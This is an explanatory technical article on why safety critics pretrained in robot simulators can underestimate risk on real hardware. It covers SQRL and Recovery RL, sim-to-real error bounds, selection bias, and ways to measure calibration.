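# Miscalibration of simulation-pretrained safety critics on real robot hardware

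## What is a safety critic, and how does a robot use one?

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a robot's next action is to lead to a violation, meaning an event the robot must avoid, such as a fall, a collision or a dropped object. The critic takes the robot's current situation and a proposed action and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. When the score is too high, the control software discards the action or substitutes a safer one. Training a critic requires examples of failure, and because failures damage real machines, engineers often gather these examples in a physics simulator. The scores then describe the simulated robot and may be wrong if the physical robot behaves differently. A score that is too low is the more serious error because it lets a dangerous action through, while one that is too high makes the robot hesitant.

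### States, actions, policies and costs

Safety critics come from reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. At each time step, the robot is in a state s, such as its joint angles and velocities or a camera image. It takes an action a, such as a motor command, and reaches a new state s′. The dynamics are the rule for how s′ depends on s and a, which is set by physics on a real robot and by a program in simulation. The controller is called a policy, written π, and in practice is a neural network that maps each state to an action or to a probability for every possible action.

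After each step, the training program computes a reward, a number that is high when the robot does well at its task. The program adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end. Later rewards count for less in this total because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Safety needs a separate signal, a cost c that equals 1 in a state that is a violation and 0 in every other state. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) defend this crude label by arguing that failures are easy to recognise, but the conditions leading to them are hard to write down in advance. Recognising a failure can still take some work. For experiments on a surgical robot arm in *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained an extra neural network to tell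 from motor currents and joint positions whether the arm was touching an obstacle.

A collision detector alone would respond too late, though. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary et al., 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car hasn't crashed yet, but no amount of braking will prevent it. The paper calls this state irrecoverable, as opposed to a safe state, in which the car always has some action that avoids a crash. A safety critic is meant to raise its score before the robot enters an irrecoverable state, so it has to estimate what will happen as well as classify the current state.

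### The critic's equation

The critic is a function Q of state and action, and for that reason some authors call it a cost Q-function. Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues define it by essentially the same equation, a version of what reinforcement learning calls a Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

The first term, c, is the cost of the current state. If the robot is in violation, c is 1, the factor (1 − c) is 0, and the score is 1. The episode ends there, so later states add nothing to the score. Otherwise, c is 0 and the score is γ times the expected score one step later. E is the average over the next states s′ that the dynamics might produce and the next actions a′ that the policy might choose.

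Every score therefore depends on both the dynamics and the behaviour that follows the action. A step toward a ledge, for example, is less risky if a cautious controller takes the next step. A score can be judged right or wrong only for a given combination of the two. In the strict sense, a critic underestimates risk when its score is below the true risk for the same state, action and subsequent behaviour.

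Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the training program works from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the cost. For each transition, it computes the right-hand side of the equation as a target, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the critic's output and that target. At first, only the violations themselves provide information. After some updates, the critic's scores rise for states one step before a violation, then for states two steps before, and so on.

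Because the target contains the critic's own output, every adjustment of the critic also changes the target. The usual remedy is a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies Q(s′, a′) in the target. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' default settings, the copy moves half a percent of the way toward the current critic at each update. They also train two critics side by side and use the larger of the two scores, which guards against chance underestimates, and they pass the output through a sigmoid function to keep it between 0 and 1.

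A safety critic is calibrated when the risk it predicts matches how often violations follow. Training produces calibration only indirectly, by making the critic's scores consistent with one another and with the violations in the training data. It does not compare the scores with outcomes on the robot that will use them.

### What the score means

A score of 0.05 means a five percent chance of a violation only when γ = 1. Since an episode stops at its first violation, the undiscounted sum of future costs is the probability that a violation ever occurs, as Thananjeyan and colleagues point out. When γ is below 1, the score depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it would come. For example, a violation that is certain to happen in exactly k steps scores γ^k.

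The consequences are large at the settings that roboticists have used. On the physical surgical arm, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.55 and the risk threshold, the score above which the system overrides a proposed action, to 0.05. A collision certain to happen in five steps scores 0.0503, just enough to trigger the override, while one certain to happen in six steps scores 0.028 and does not trigger it. Srinivasan and colleagues used defaults of 0.7 and 0.1, which put the cut-off between six and seven steps. The table gives both cases, calculated from the equation, and shows how probable a violation at each distance must be for its score to exceed the threshold, assuming no other danger.

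| Steps until the violation | Score if certain, γ = 0.55 | Probability needed to exceed 0.05 | Score if certain, γ = 0.7 | Probability needed to exceed 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 9% | 0.700 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.303 | 17% | 0.490 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.166 | 30% | 0.343 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.092 | 55% | 0.240 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.0503 | 99% | 0.168 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.028 | never | 0.118 | 85% |
| 7 | 0.015 | never | 0.082 | never |

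At the surgical arm's settings, the override responds the same way to a 9% chance of a collision on the next step and a near-certain collision five steps away. But an underestimate affects these two kinds of danger differently. If the critic reports only 55% of the true score, its warning of an otherwise certain collision comes one step late, with four steps left instead of five, which may still be enough. For a 15% chance of a slip on the next step, the same error lowers the score from 0.083 to 0.045, so the action goes ahead, and there is no later step at which to prevent the slip.

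Raising γ toward 1 brings the critic's output closer to a real probability, but it can also stop the critic from separating safe states from unsafe ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic for simulated navigation tasks at several values of γ. Higher values gave earlier and more gradual warning near obstacles, but when γ was too high, high scores spread across the whole map. Across all their domains, they used γ values from 0.5 to 0.85 and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. A short horizon is probably harmless for an arm that moves in small position increments and can stop almost at once. It would be a poor choice for the car near the curb, which may become irrecoverable well over five time steps before it crashes. Sue and colleagues argue that discounting also shrinks any fixed penalty for failure, which blurs the line between safe and irrecoverable states. They propose a penalty that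 grows over the episode at the same rate that discounting would shrink it.

### SQRL: masking risky actions

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. An agent learns about danger in a setting where failure is tolerable, then uses that knowledge in a setting where it is not. The method has two phases.

In the pretraining phase, the robot practises an easy version of its task and is allowed to fail. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, trains the policy and rewards varied actions as well as success, so the data include plenty of mistakes. Periodically, the program runs the current policy with the critic's filter switched on, stores those runs in a small separate memory, and updates the critic from them.

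The critic learns from a separate memory of filtered behaviour. If it learned from everything the policy had done, including its clumsy early attempts, a careful action would get a high score because a reckless one had once followed it. During pretraining, the program also picks actions whose scores lie just under the threshold, since those are the most informative about where the boundary runs. Unlike the theory, the implementation draws the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy when computing the target, because early in training the critic rejected nearly everything.

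In the next phase the robot learns a harder task. At every time step the following happens:

1. The policy samples a number of candidate actions.
2. The critic scores each one, and the filter removes those above the threshold.
3. The robot executes one of the remaining actions, chosen in proportion to the policy's own preference for it.
4. If no candidate passes, the robot executes the one with the lowest score.

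Meanwhile the policy keeps learning from the new task's rewards, with an added penalty that steers it toward actions the critic scores as safe. Srinivasan and colleagues call this phase fine-tuning, meaning further training of the already trained policy on data from the new task. The published algorithm for this phase does not update the critic, which stays as it was at the end of pretraining.

A lower threshold makes the agent more cautious. In a simulated navigation task with two lava pits on either side of a narrow bridge, the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues tune both the threshold and γ during pretraining, because testing bad values on the real task would be unsafe.

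They also prove that every policy the method produces during learning keeps its discounted chance of failure below the threshold. The proof needs four assumptions: the critic's estimates are exact for every state and action the robot has experienced, the pretraining data cover everything the robot will encounter later, a safe action exists in every safe state, and any possible transition into failure has a probability above the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues state explicitly that these assumptions hold for the analysis and not for the experiments. The first two are hard to satisfy when a frozen critic is used in a new environment, and they list handling queries unlike the training data as future work.

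The experiments still went well. In the lava task, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot, pretrained to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then required to walk at 0.4, fell about 5% of the time. With the same learning algorithm but no critic, it fell roughly three times as often. A simulated five-fingered hand rotating a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any competing method, but rotated it less well than with the unfiltered policy. In one variant, Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction under the walking robot's feet by 25% between the two phases, and in another they randomised friction and body masses. These variants changed the dynamics, but both phases were simulated.

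### Recovery RL: switching between two policies

In SQRL, a single policy has to both pursue the task and stay safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that these two aims interfere with each other during learning, so they divide the work between two policies. A task policy works toward the robot's goal without regard to safety, and a recovery policy acts only to lower the critic's score.

Training begins with a stock of recorded transitions that includes violations. These need not show the task at all; they show ways of failing. From this stock the program pretrains both the critic and the recovery policy. Then the robot starts on its task, and each time step runs as follows:

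1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic scores the proposal.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, the robot executes the proposal. Otherwise the recovery policy supplies a different action, and the robot executes that.
4. The program records the outcome in two memories. The memory for the critic and the recovery policy stores the action that the robot really took. The memory for the task policy stores the action that the task policy proposed, even if the robot never took it.
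5. All three networks train on the new data, so the critic goes on learning during the task.

The relabelling in step 4 records an action the robot didn't take, but the method hardly works without it. Suppose a task policy keeps proposing to drive through a wall, and the recovery policy steers away each time. If the program credited the result to the steering, the task policy would never learn what happens when it proposes driving at the wall. With relabelling, it learns that this proposal moves the robot backwards. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this step in a simulated block-lifting task, the robot rarely succeeded.

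The *Recovery RL* project page (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues) shows how the task and recovery policies interact in a simulated maze. Early in training, the task policy heads straight for the goal through the walls and the recovery policy keeps pulling it back, so the agent bounces back and forth. Later the agent reaches the goal with occasional interventions, and by the end it needs hardly any.

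The recovery policy comes in two forms. In the model-free form, a network is trained to output actions that the critic scores low. In the model-based form, the program learns to predict the next states and searches for a sequence of actions with low predicted scores. Both forms rely on the critic to decide whether to intervene and to choose what to do instead, so an error in the critic can prevent a needed intervention or lead to the wrong recovery action. The model-based form did much better in the simulated block-lifting tasks, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

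Both methods are examples of a safety filter, a mechanism that checks proposed actions and changes the dangerous ones. Newer filters combine their features. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter leaves a proposed action unchanged if it passes the critic's check. Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest action that passes, and if the search fails, a learned fallback policy takes over. The task policy trains with the same filter it will have when deployed, so it learns to avoid unnecessary interventions.

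### Why pretrain in simulation

Every version of this design needs failures in its training data, and someone has to produce them. Thananjeyan and colleagues used 6,000 transitions for the surgical arm, 649 of which contained violations. That is acceptable when a violation is a light touch against a 3D-printed obstacle, but several hundred falls by a walking humanoid would be much harder to accept.

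In simulation, a fall damages nothing and the robot can be reset at once. Training is also fast. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a single graphics processor, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports that this kind of parallel training can produce robust policies in minutes instead of days. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes training in simulation followed by transfer to hardware as an emerging leading paradigm in robotics. These three works are about controllers in general, but a team that already trains its task policy in a simulator has good reason to train the safety critic there too, because training the policy already produces falls for the critic to learn from. However, a simulator only approximates physics, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) stresses that the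 difference from reality consists of many separate gaps rather than one.

Neither of the two founding papers showed that a critic trained in simulation can keep a real robot safe. Srinivasan and colleagues list simulation as one possible source of pretraining data, along with human supervision, slow movement and records of past accidents, but they trained and tested SQRL entirely in simulation and left real robots to future work. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested their method on a real robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical system with rather imprecise control, and it did better than the two alternatives they tried there. However, they trained the critic for that experiment without a simulator. They collected its 6,000 transitions on the same arm by placing it at random positions and steering it toward the nearest obstacle, so any errors the critic made did not come from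 a mismatch between simulated and real dynamics.

Some later work does move critics from simulation to hardware. Sue and colleagues trained theirs in a simulator fitted to data from a soft silicone limb, then used it on the limb itself. *λ-Reachability* (2026) trained a safety value function for humanoid robots entirely in simulation and used hardware only to evaluate it. Some critics are still tested only in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trained its critic on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 and tested it with simulated shifts in terrain, noise and pushes. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) makes the most use of the real robot. It started its critics from simulation-trained networks and trained them further on data from a real Unitree G1 humanoid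 before using them to filter that robot's actions.

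## Why would a critic trained in simulation underestimate risk on the robot?

Suppose a wheeled robot drives toward a wall at 2 m/s and then brakes as hard as it can. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². The robot needs 0.25 m to stop if μ is 0.8 and 0.51 m if μ is 0.4. If it starts braking 0.4 m from the wall, it therefore stops in time when μ is 0.8 but hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s when μ is 0.4.

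Suppose an engineer trains a safety critic in a simulator where the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, but the laboratory floor has a μ of 0.4. The critic gives full braking at 0.4 m from the wall a risk score of 0. That score is correct in the simulator, but in the laboratory the robot is certain to crash. More training in the same simulator would not correct the score, because the simulated robot never hits the wall when it brakes from that distance.

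The critic's equation averages over the next states that the dynamics might produce. During pretraining these are the simulator's dynamics, and Srinivasan and colleagues define the next state as coming from the pretraining environment. With enough data and a large enough network, the critic learns the risk of one policy under simulated transitions. It can therefore be perfectly calibrated in simulation and still underestimate risk on the robot.

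### How one-step differences add up

The size of the error follows from the critic's equation. Let Q_sim be the exact score in the simulator and Q_real the exact score on the robot, with the same policy in both. V_sim(s) is the average of Q_sim(s, a) over the actions the policy might take in state s, and V_real(s) is the same average for the robot. E_sim and E_real are averages over the next states that the simulator and the real world would produce. For any state that is not itself a violation,

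Q_real(s, a) − Q_sim(s, a) = γ · E_real[V_real(s′)] − γ · E_sim[V_sim(s′)]

Adding and subtracting γ · E_real[V_sim(s′)] gives

Q_real(s, a) − Q_sim(s, a) = γ · d(s, a) + γ · E_real[V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)]

where d(s, a) = E_real[V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)].

The quantity d compares the two worlds over a single step. It is positive when the real world sends the robot to states that score worse, by the simulator's own scores, than the states the simulator predicted. The last term is the original gap again, one step later and in a state that the real robot has reached. Substituting the equation into itself over and over gives the error identity:

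Q_real(s₀, a₀) − Q_sim(s₀, a₀) = E_real[γ · d(s₀, a₀) + γ² · d(s₁, a₁) + γ³ · d(s₂, a₂) + …]

The sum runs along real trajectories, stops at the first violation, and is exact however large the mismatch. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls the general form the telescoping lemma, and *MoMA* (2024) proves the same identity for rewards.

The braking robot illustrates the identity. Suppose its control software acts every 0.05 seconds and γ is 0.9. On the slippery floor the robot crashes at the sixth step, so the true score at the start is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, while the simulated score is 0. For the first three steps d is zero because, although the real robot is moving faster than the simulated one would be, the simulated brakes could still stop it from each state it reaches. On the fourth step it slides to within 0.08 m of the wall at 1.2 m/s, where even the simulated brakes would fail. The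 score jumps from 0 to 0.81, and this one step accounts for the whole error. The critic raises an alarm only 0.1 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash.

The identity also gives a limit on the error. Total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so d can never exceed the TV between the simulated and real next-state distributions. If TV now stands for the largest such distance over all states and actions, then

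|Q_real − Q_sim| ≤ γ·TV + γ²·TV + γ³·TV + … = γ·TV/(1 − γ)

The version in *MoMA* replaces the largest distance with an average over the states and actions that occur under the real dynamics. This is more useful for a robot because simulator errors are harmless in states the robot never reaches.

### A worked example

Suppose each step of a gait carries a fixed chance p of a fall and otherwise leaves the robot in the same condition. The critic's score then satisfies Q = γ · (p + (1 − p) · Q), so Q = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Let p be 0.01 in simulation and 0.05 on the robot, with γ at 0.9. The simulated score is 0.009/0.109 = 0.083, and the true score is 0.045/0.145 = 0.310. With a risk threshold of 0.2, a filter that uses the simulated score allows a gait it should block.

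The identity reproduces this gap. At each step, a fall is 0.04 more likely in the real world than in simulation. A fall scores 1 and staying upright scores 0.083, so d = 0.04 × (1 − 0.083) = 0.0367. The robot stays upright at each step with probability 0.95, so the sum is 0.9 × 0.0367/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.228, which equals 0.310 − 0.083 before rounding. The bound gives 0.9 × 0.04/0.1 = 0.36.

The bound is loose because it adds the full 0.04 at every step, even after the robot has fallen. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this by tracking how much probability the two models still share. Rescaled to a score between 0 and 1, their bound is γ·TV/(1 − γ + γ·TV), or 0.265 in this example. They also show that no smaller bound is possible, by constructing a pair of models that reaches it. For a safety critic, one model in this pair never fails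 and the other fails with probability TV at every step. The worst case for a given mismatch is therefore a hazard that the simulator omits entirely.

The same two failure chances give very different numbers at other discount factors:

| γ | Score in simulation | Score on the robot | Gap | Lobel and Parr's limit | γ·TV/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
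| 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 0.265 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.832 | 0.334 | 0.798 | 3.96 |

A short horizon reduces the absolute error but doesn't make the filter safer, because engineers pair short horizons with low thresholds. The first two rows use the γ values from the surgical arm and SQRL's defaults, which were paired with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1. In both cases, this mismatch would put the simulated score below the threshold and the true score just above it. At a γ of 0.99, the simple bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't constrain the score.

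Total variation (TV) also ignores how far apart the two worlds' next states are. If both worlds are deterministic, a difference of even a millimetre makes TV 1, as with the braking robot, where the bound is 9. Some researchers therefore measure that distance instead. As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance by which one distribution would have to shift to become the other, and multiply it by the steepest rate at which the score changes between neighbouring states. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a related bound for deterministic dynamics, and the bound also requires that small differences in state do not grow too fast from step to step.

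These bounds suit smooth problems better than falls and collisions. The braking robot's score jumps from zero at the critical distance, so it has no finite rate of change there. Random noise would turn the jump into a slope, but probably a steep one. According to As and colleagues, nobody can know either the rate or the distance without data from the real system. The bounds show which quantities matter, but an engineer with only a simulator cannot compute how wrong the critic is.

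### Which way the error goes

The identity does not require d to be positive. If the simulator has the 5% chance of a fall and the robot has the 1% chance, the critic's score is 0.310 instead of the correct 0.083, and the filter blocks an acceptable gait. Positive and negative values of d can also cancel along a trajectory.

Simulators can make a robot look either less or more capable than it is. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, simplified contact models can produce spurious forces and unstable grasps, which would make a simulated hand drop things that a real hand holds. But many of the simplifications the survey lists make the simulated robot more capable than the real one. For example, simulators rarely model batteries. A motor's torque scales with battery voltage, which drops under load, so a sudden hard movement gets less torque on the robot than in simulation. A legged robot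 needs such a movement to catch itself when it stumbles. Simulated joints also tend to lack the play and wear of real ones. The critic will tend to underestimate risk when the simulator mostly leaves out physics that makes recovery harder, although I know of no law that guarantees it.

Whether a test raises or lowers friction matters for the same reason. Srinivasan and colleagues' walking test increased friction by 25%, which would shorten the braking robot's stopping distance by a fifth. A critic that handles the extra grip may still fail on ice.

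### Why the low errors matter most

Even if a critic overestimated and underestimated risk equally often, it would tend to underestimate the risk of the actions the robot executes, because the filter passes actions with low scores. Suppose a policy proposes ten actions, each with a true risk of 0.25, and the threshold is 0.2, so the filter should reject all ten. Suppose also that each score is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal chance, independently of the others. On average five actions score 0.15 and pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. The critic's expected error over all ten proposals is zero, but it underestimates the risk of every action that passes by 0.1.

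One network produces all the scores, so its errors on similar actions are unlikely to be independent. If all ten errors were the same, the whole batch would pass half the time and fail the other half, but every action that passed would still have too low a score.

Training strengthens the effect. SQRL's task policy and the recovery policy in *Recovery RL* both learn to prefer actions to which the critic gives low risk scores. An action can score low because it is safe or because the critic has missed its risk, and the policies have no way to separate the two cases. The better they optimise, the more they favour actions whose risk the critic underestimates, along with actions that are safe.

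Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect for rewards and call it simulation optimisation bias. An engineer draws n sets of physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and tunes a policy to do as well as possible on average in those n simulated worlds. The best average in the sample is, in expectation, at least as high as the best average that any policy could achieve over all possible worlds:

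E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max E[J(θ)]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J is its performance in one world, and Ĵₙ is its average performance over the n sampled worlds. The inequality holds even when the parameter errors average to zero, because the maximum favours policies that happen to do well in the sampled worlds. For a quantity that the engineer minimises, such as risk, the estimate comes out too low. Muratore and colleagues show that an upper estimate of the policy's shortfall decreases, in expectation, as n grows. Their argument assumes that the real robot's parameters come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. More samples would not reveal an effect that is missing from every simulated world.

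In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) ask which policy would exploit a simulator most. They consider an agent in the real environment whose reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error there. The maximum reward this agent could collect, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on the gap between simulated and real performance for every policy. A policy that visits large errors can still have a small gap, because this is only an upper limit. In their navigation example, a simulator learned from randomly collected data was inaccurate near a windy gap in a wall, and the agent had to pass through that gap to reach the other side. All of their experiments used software environments in place of the real world and concerned rewards rather than a safety critic.

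Optimising for reward also uses up any safety margin. In an example from As and colleagues, a robot chooses between a rewarding action and a less rewarding one, and the simulator understates the danger of both by the same small amount ε. In simulation, the rewarding action's cost is exactly at the permitted limit, so the policy takes it. In reality, that action exceeds the limit by ε, while the other would have stayed within it. The policy is therefore unsafe however small ε is.

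Something similar happened to the policies that Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, trained for a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 10 per episode. All five methods they compared finished training with average costs between 9.46 and 9.95. In new simulated environments, the average cost rose from 9.70 to 29.62 for the policy trained with a single set of physical parameters, and from 9.63 to 35.92 for a policy trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training.

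As and colleagues saw the same pattern on hardware. They trained policies with domain randomisation in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The policies stayed within their cost limits in simulation but exceeded them on both robots. These results measure total costs for whole policies, not a critic's scores for single actions. They also don't separate the effect of selection from plain mismatch. Separating the two would require running a policy that had never optimised against the simulator and checking whether its costs rose less.

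### Errors that better physics would not remove

A critic can also fail on a robot whose dynamics match the simulator's exactly. This can happen for three reasons, each of which can cause the braking robot to hit the wall.

The robot's sensors may give the critic wrong information. Suppose the floor has a friction coefficient of 0.4 in both simulation and reality, so a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 0.51 m to stop, but the real robot's distance reading arrives 0.05 seconds late. The robot is then 0.1 m closer to the wall than the reading indicates. At a reading of 0.55 m, the critic scores full braking as safe, which would be correct at that distance, but the robot is actually at 0.45 m and will crash. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of force-based grasping with a robotic hand, lists this perceptual gap separately from differences in how motors behave, because simulations often supply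 perfect positions and joint angles that a real robot must estimate from noisy sensors. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same separation, with one theorem covering errors in the simulated dynamics and rewards and another adding errors in the function that turns states into observations.

The critic can also underestimate risk if the policy changes after the critic is trained. Suppose the friction coefficient is 0.8 both in simulation and on the robot, and the critic learned from a policy that always brakes fully. If the robot later carries something fragile and its new policy brakes at half strength, the stopping distance doubles to 0.51 m, and the old score of 0 at 0.4 m is wrong again. In the error identity, a new policy adds a term at each later step, equal to the difference between the simulated scores of the actions it takes and those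 the old policy would have taken. Any method that trains a critic on one policy and then lets the policy keep learning can introduce this error, even if it is used only in simulation.

Finally, the robot may enter states that were absent from training. If the simulated robot never drove faster than 1.5 m/s, the critic's score at 2 m/s is an extrapolation, and the network outputs a number that looks like any other. The total error of a trained critic Q̂ therefore has two parts:

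Q_real − Q̂ = (Q_real − Q_sim) + (Q_sim − Q̂)

The error identity covers the first bracket. The second bracket is the learning error, which an engineer can check in the simulator, and simulation-only experiments have also measured underestimation. The two parts interact on a robot because a mismatch in friction or motor strength carries it into half-slipped postures that the simulated robot never reached, where the learning error is probably largest. *Closing the Reality Gap* describes unseen states as partly caused by the other gaps and able to persist even after training with randomised physics.

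### Which assumptions of SQRL's theorem fail

In SQRL's safety theorem, Srinivasan and colleagues allow the new task to have different dynamics from the pretraining environment. But the proof assumes that the critic is accurate, and they define accuracy under the pretraining dynamics.

In a small example, a robot can stand still, walk across a tile or step off a ledge. In the simulator, standing and walking never end in a fall, and stepping off always does. The real tile is wet, and each step on it carries a 30% chance of a fall. SQRL's default settings are γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. All four assumptions hold as written: the critic is exact for the simulator, the pretraining data include every state and action, a safe action (standing still) is always available, and every possible fall has a probability above the threshold. Yet the critic gives walking a score of 0 and the filter allows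 it, although its true score is 0.21/0.51 = 0.41.

The proof breaks at the step where the filter is supposed to have already removed any action that could lead to a failure. That is true only if the scores reflect the transitions the robot will experience. The theorem therefore requires the critic to be accurate under the new dynamics, which is a stronger assumption than the one Srinivasan and colleagues state, and it fails when the simulated and real dynamics don't match.

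It is also hard to keep assuming after transfer that the pretraining data cover everything the robot will meet. A simulator with rigid parts cannot produce the states of a robot whose legs flex under load. Other changes are harder to notice because they are missing from the recorded state. If the state contains joint angles and speeds but not battery voltage, a robot with a weak battery can respond differently from the simulated robot even in a state that appears thousands of times in the training data. The accuracy assumption then fails even though the data cover the state. Further training on the robot, as in the Unitree G1 humanoid study, can address both problems.

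The theorem's other two assumptions are doubtful even in simulation. The theorem counts irrecoverable states, such as that of the car near the curb, as safe, but they offer no safe action. It also requires every possible failure to have a probability above the threshold, which excludes small, repeated risks. At a threshold of 0.1, the theorem does not cover a gait with a 5% chance of a fall at each step, however accurate the critic is.

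## How can a critic's errors be measured on a real robot?

A robot's log contains the critic's scores and the outcomes that followed, but not the true risk. A single fall after a score of 0.3 doesn't show that the score was wrong, since a 30% risk leads to a fall three times in ten. An engineer has to compare many scores with many outcomes, and on hardware every bad outcome does some harm.

### What to compare a score with

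When γ is below 1, the outcomes need the same discounting as the scores. An action's outcome is γ^k if the first violation comes k steps later, and 0 if no violation follows. If the critic is calibrated, the outcomes of all the actions it scores near 0.3 average about 0.3. Without the discounting, even a perfect critic's scores seem too low. For example, at a γ of 0.9, the correct score for a fall that is certain to come in five steps is 0.59, but an engineer who counts every fall as 1 would expect a score of 1.

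Logs can also end before a violation has had time to happen. *λ-Reachability* assumes that a humanoid in a safe state at the end of a run would have stayed safe, and warns that this can bias its labels. Discounting limits the problem, because at a γ of 0.9, a violation 44 or more steps away adds less than 0.01 to the outcome. An engineer can therefore exclude all actions within 44 steps of a run's scheduled end. The same cutoff has to apply to runs that ended in a fall, because dropping late actions only from the safe runs would make falls look too common.

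Instead of a discounted score, a critic can predict safety at a fixed horizon. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on camera images from a small real car to predict whether the car would be on its track a set number of frames later, up to 50. A prediction of 0.8 means an 80% chance that it will be. A discounted score can't be converted into this kind of probability because it combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen.

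### Measures of calibration and detection

A reliability curve shows calibration most directly. The engineer sorts the scores into bins and plots the average outcome in each bin against the average score. Points above the diagonal mean that the critic underestimates risk. Expected calibration error, ECE, reduces the curve to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of scores in each bin:

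ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |average outcome in bin b − average score in bin b|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each of the critic's scores and the corresponding outcome. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that it rewards both reliability and sharpness, where sharpness means that predictions move away from the overall rate. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

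Other measures depend on the risk threshold. The miss rate is the share of violations that happen without an alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of safe runs that trigger no alarm. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) reports balanced accuracy for a real robot arm.

These measures can conflict sharply. Suppose ten of a robot's 100 runs end in a fall, and three critics each score every run once, with γ = 1 and a threshold of 0.2. The constant critic gives every run 0.1. The low critic gives 0.15 to the runs that end in a fall and 0.01 to the others. The high critic gives these two groups 0.95 and 0.1, respectively.

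| Critic | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Falls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Low | 0.094 | 0.072 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 of 10 |
| High | 0.095 | 0.009 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 10 |

The constant critic has a perfect ECE but is useless because it gives every run the same score. The low and high critics have almost the same ECE, although the low critic misses every fall and the high critic catches them all, because ECE ignores the direction of the error. The low critic still ranks the runs perfectly, so a threshold of 0.1 would make it an excellent alarm, but an engineer who chose 0.2 in simulation would have no warning that the scores had shrunk on the robot.

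The direction of calibration error also matters in real data. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a model that judges whether a robot has completed its task. Its ECE rose from 0.032 on a familiar type of robot to 0.148 in unseen settings, and the reliability curve showed that it often underestimated success. Underestimation is cautious when a model judges success but dangerous when a critic predicts risk. Rescaling scores can also improve calibration without changing their ranking. In a simulated test in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), rescaling lowered the ECE of collision predictions from 0.072 to 0.052, but the AUROC stayed at 0.887 because it depends only on the ranking.

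Averages over time steps hide rare events. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), 108 of 600 simulated navigation runs ended in a collision, but collisions made up only 0.06% of the 188,728 time steps. A detector that always predicted no collision would be right on 99.94% of time steps and miss all 108 collisions. The useful part of a safety critic's reliability curve is the region around the threshold, where an error changes what the robot does.

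A miss rate counts an alarm as a success even if it comes one step before impact. *λ-Reachability* uses temporal recall to measure how early an alarm comes. Temporal recall is the time from the first alarm to the violation, divided by the time from the start of the run to the violation. A critic that raises an alarm at the first step of every run scores 100%, so this number means little without a count of false alarms.

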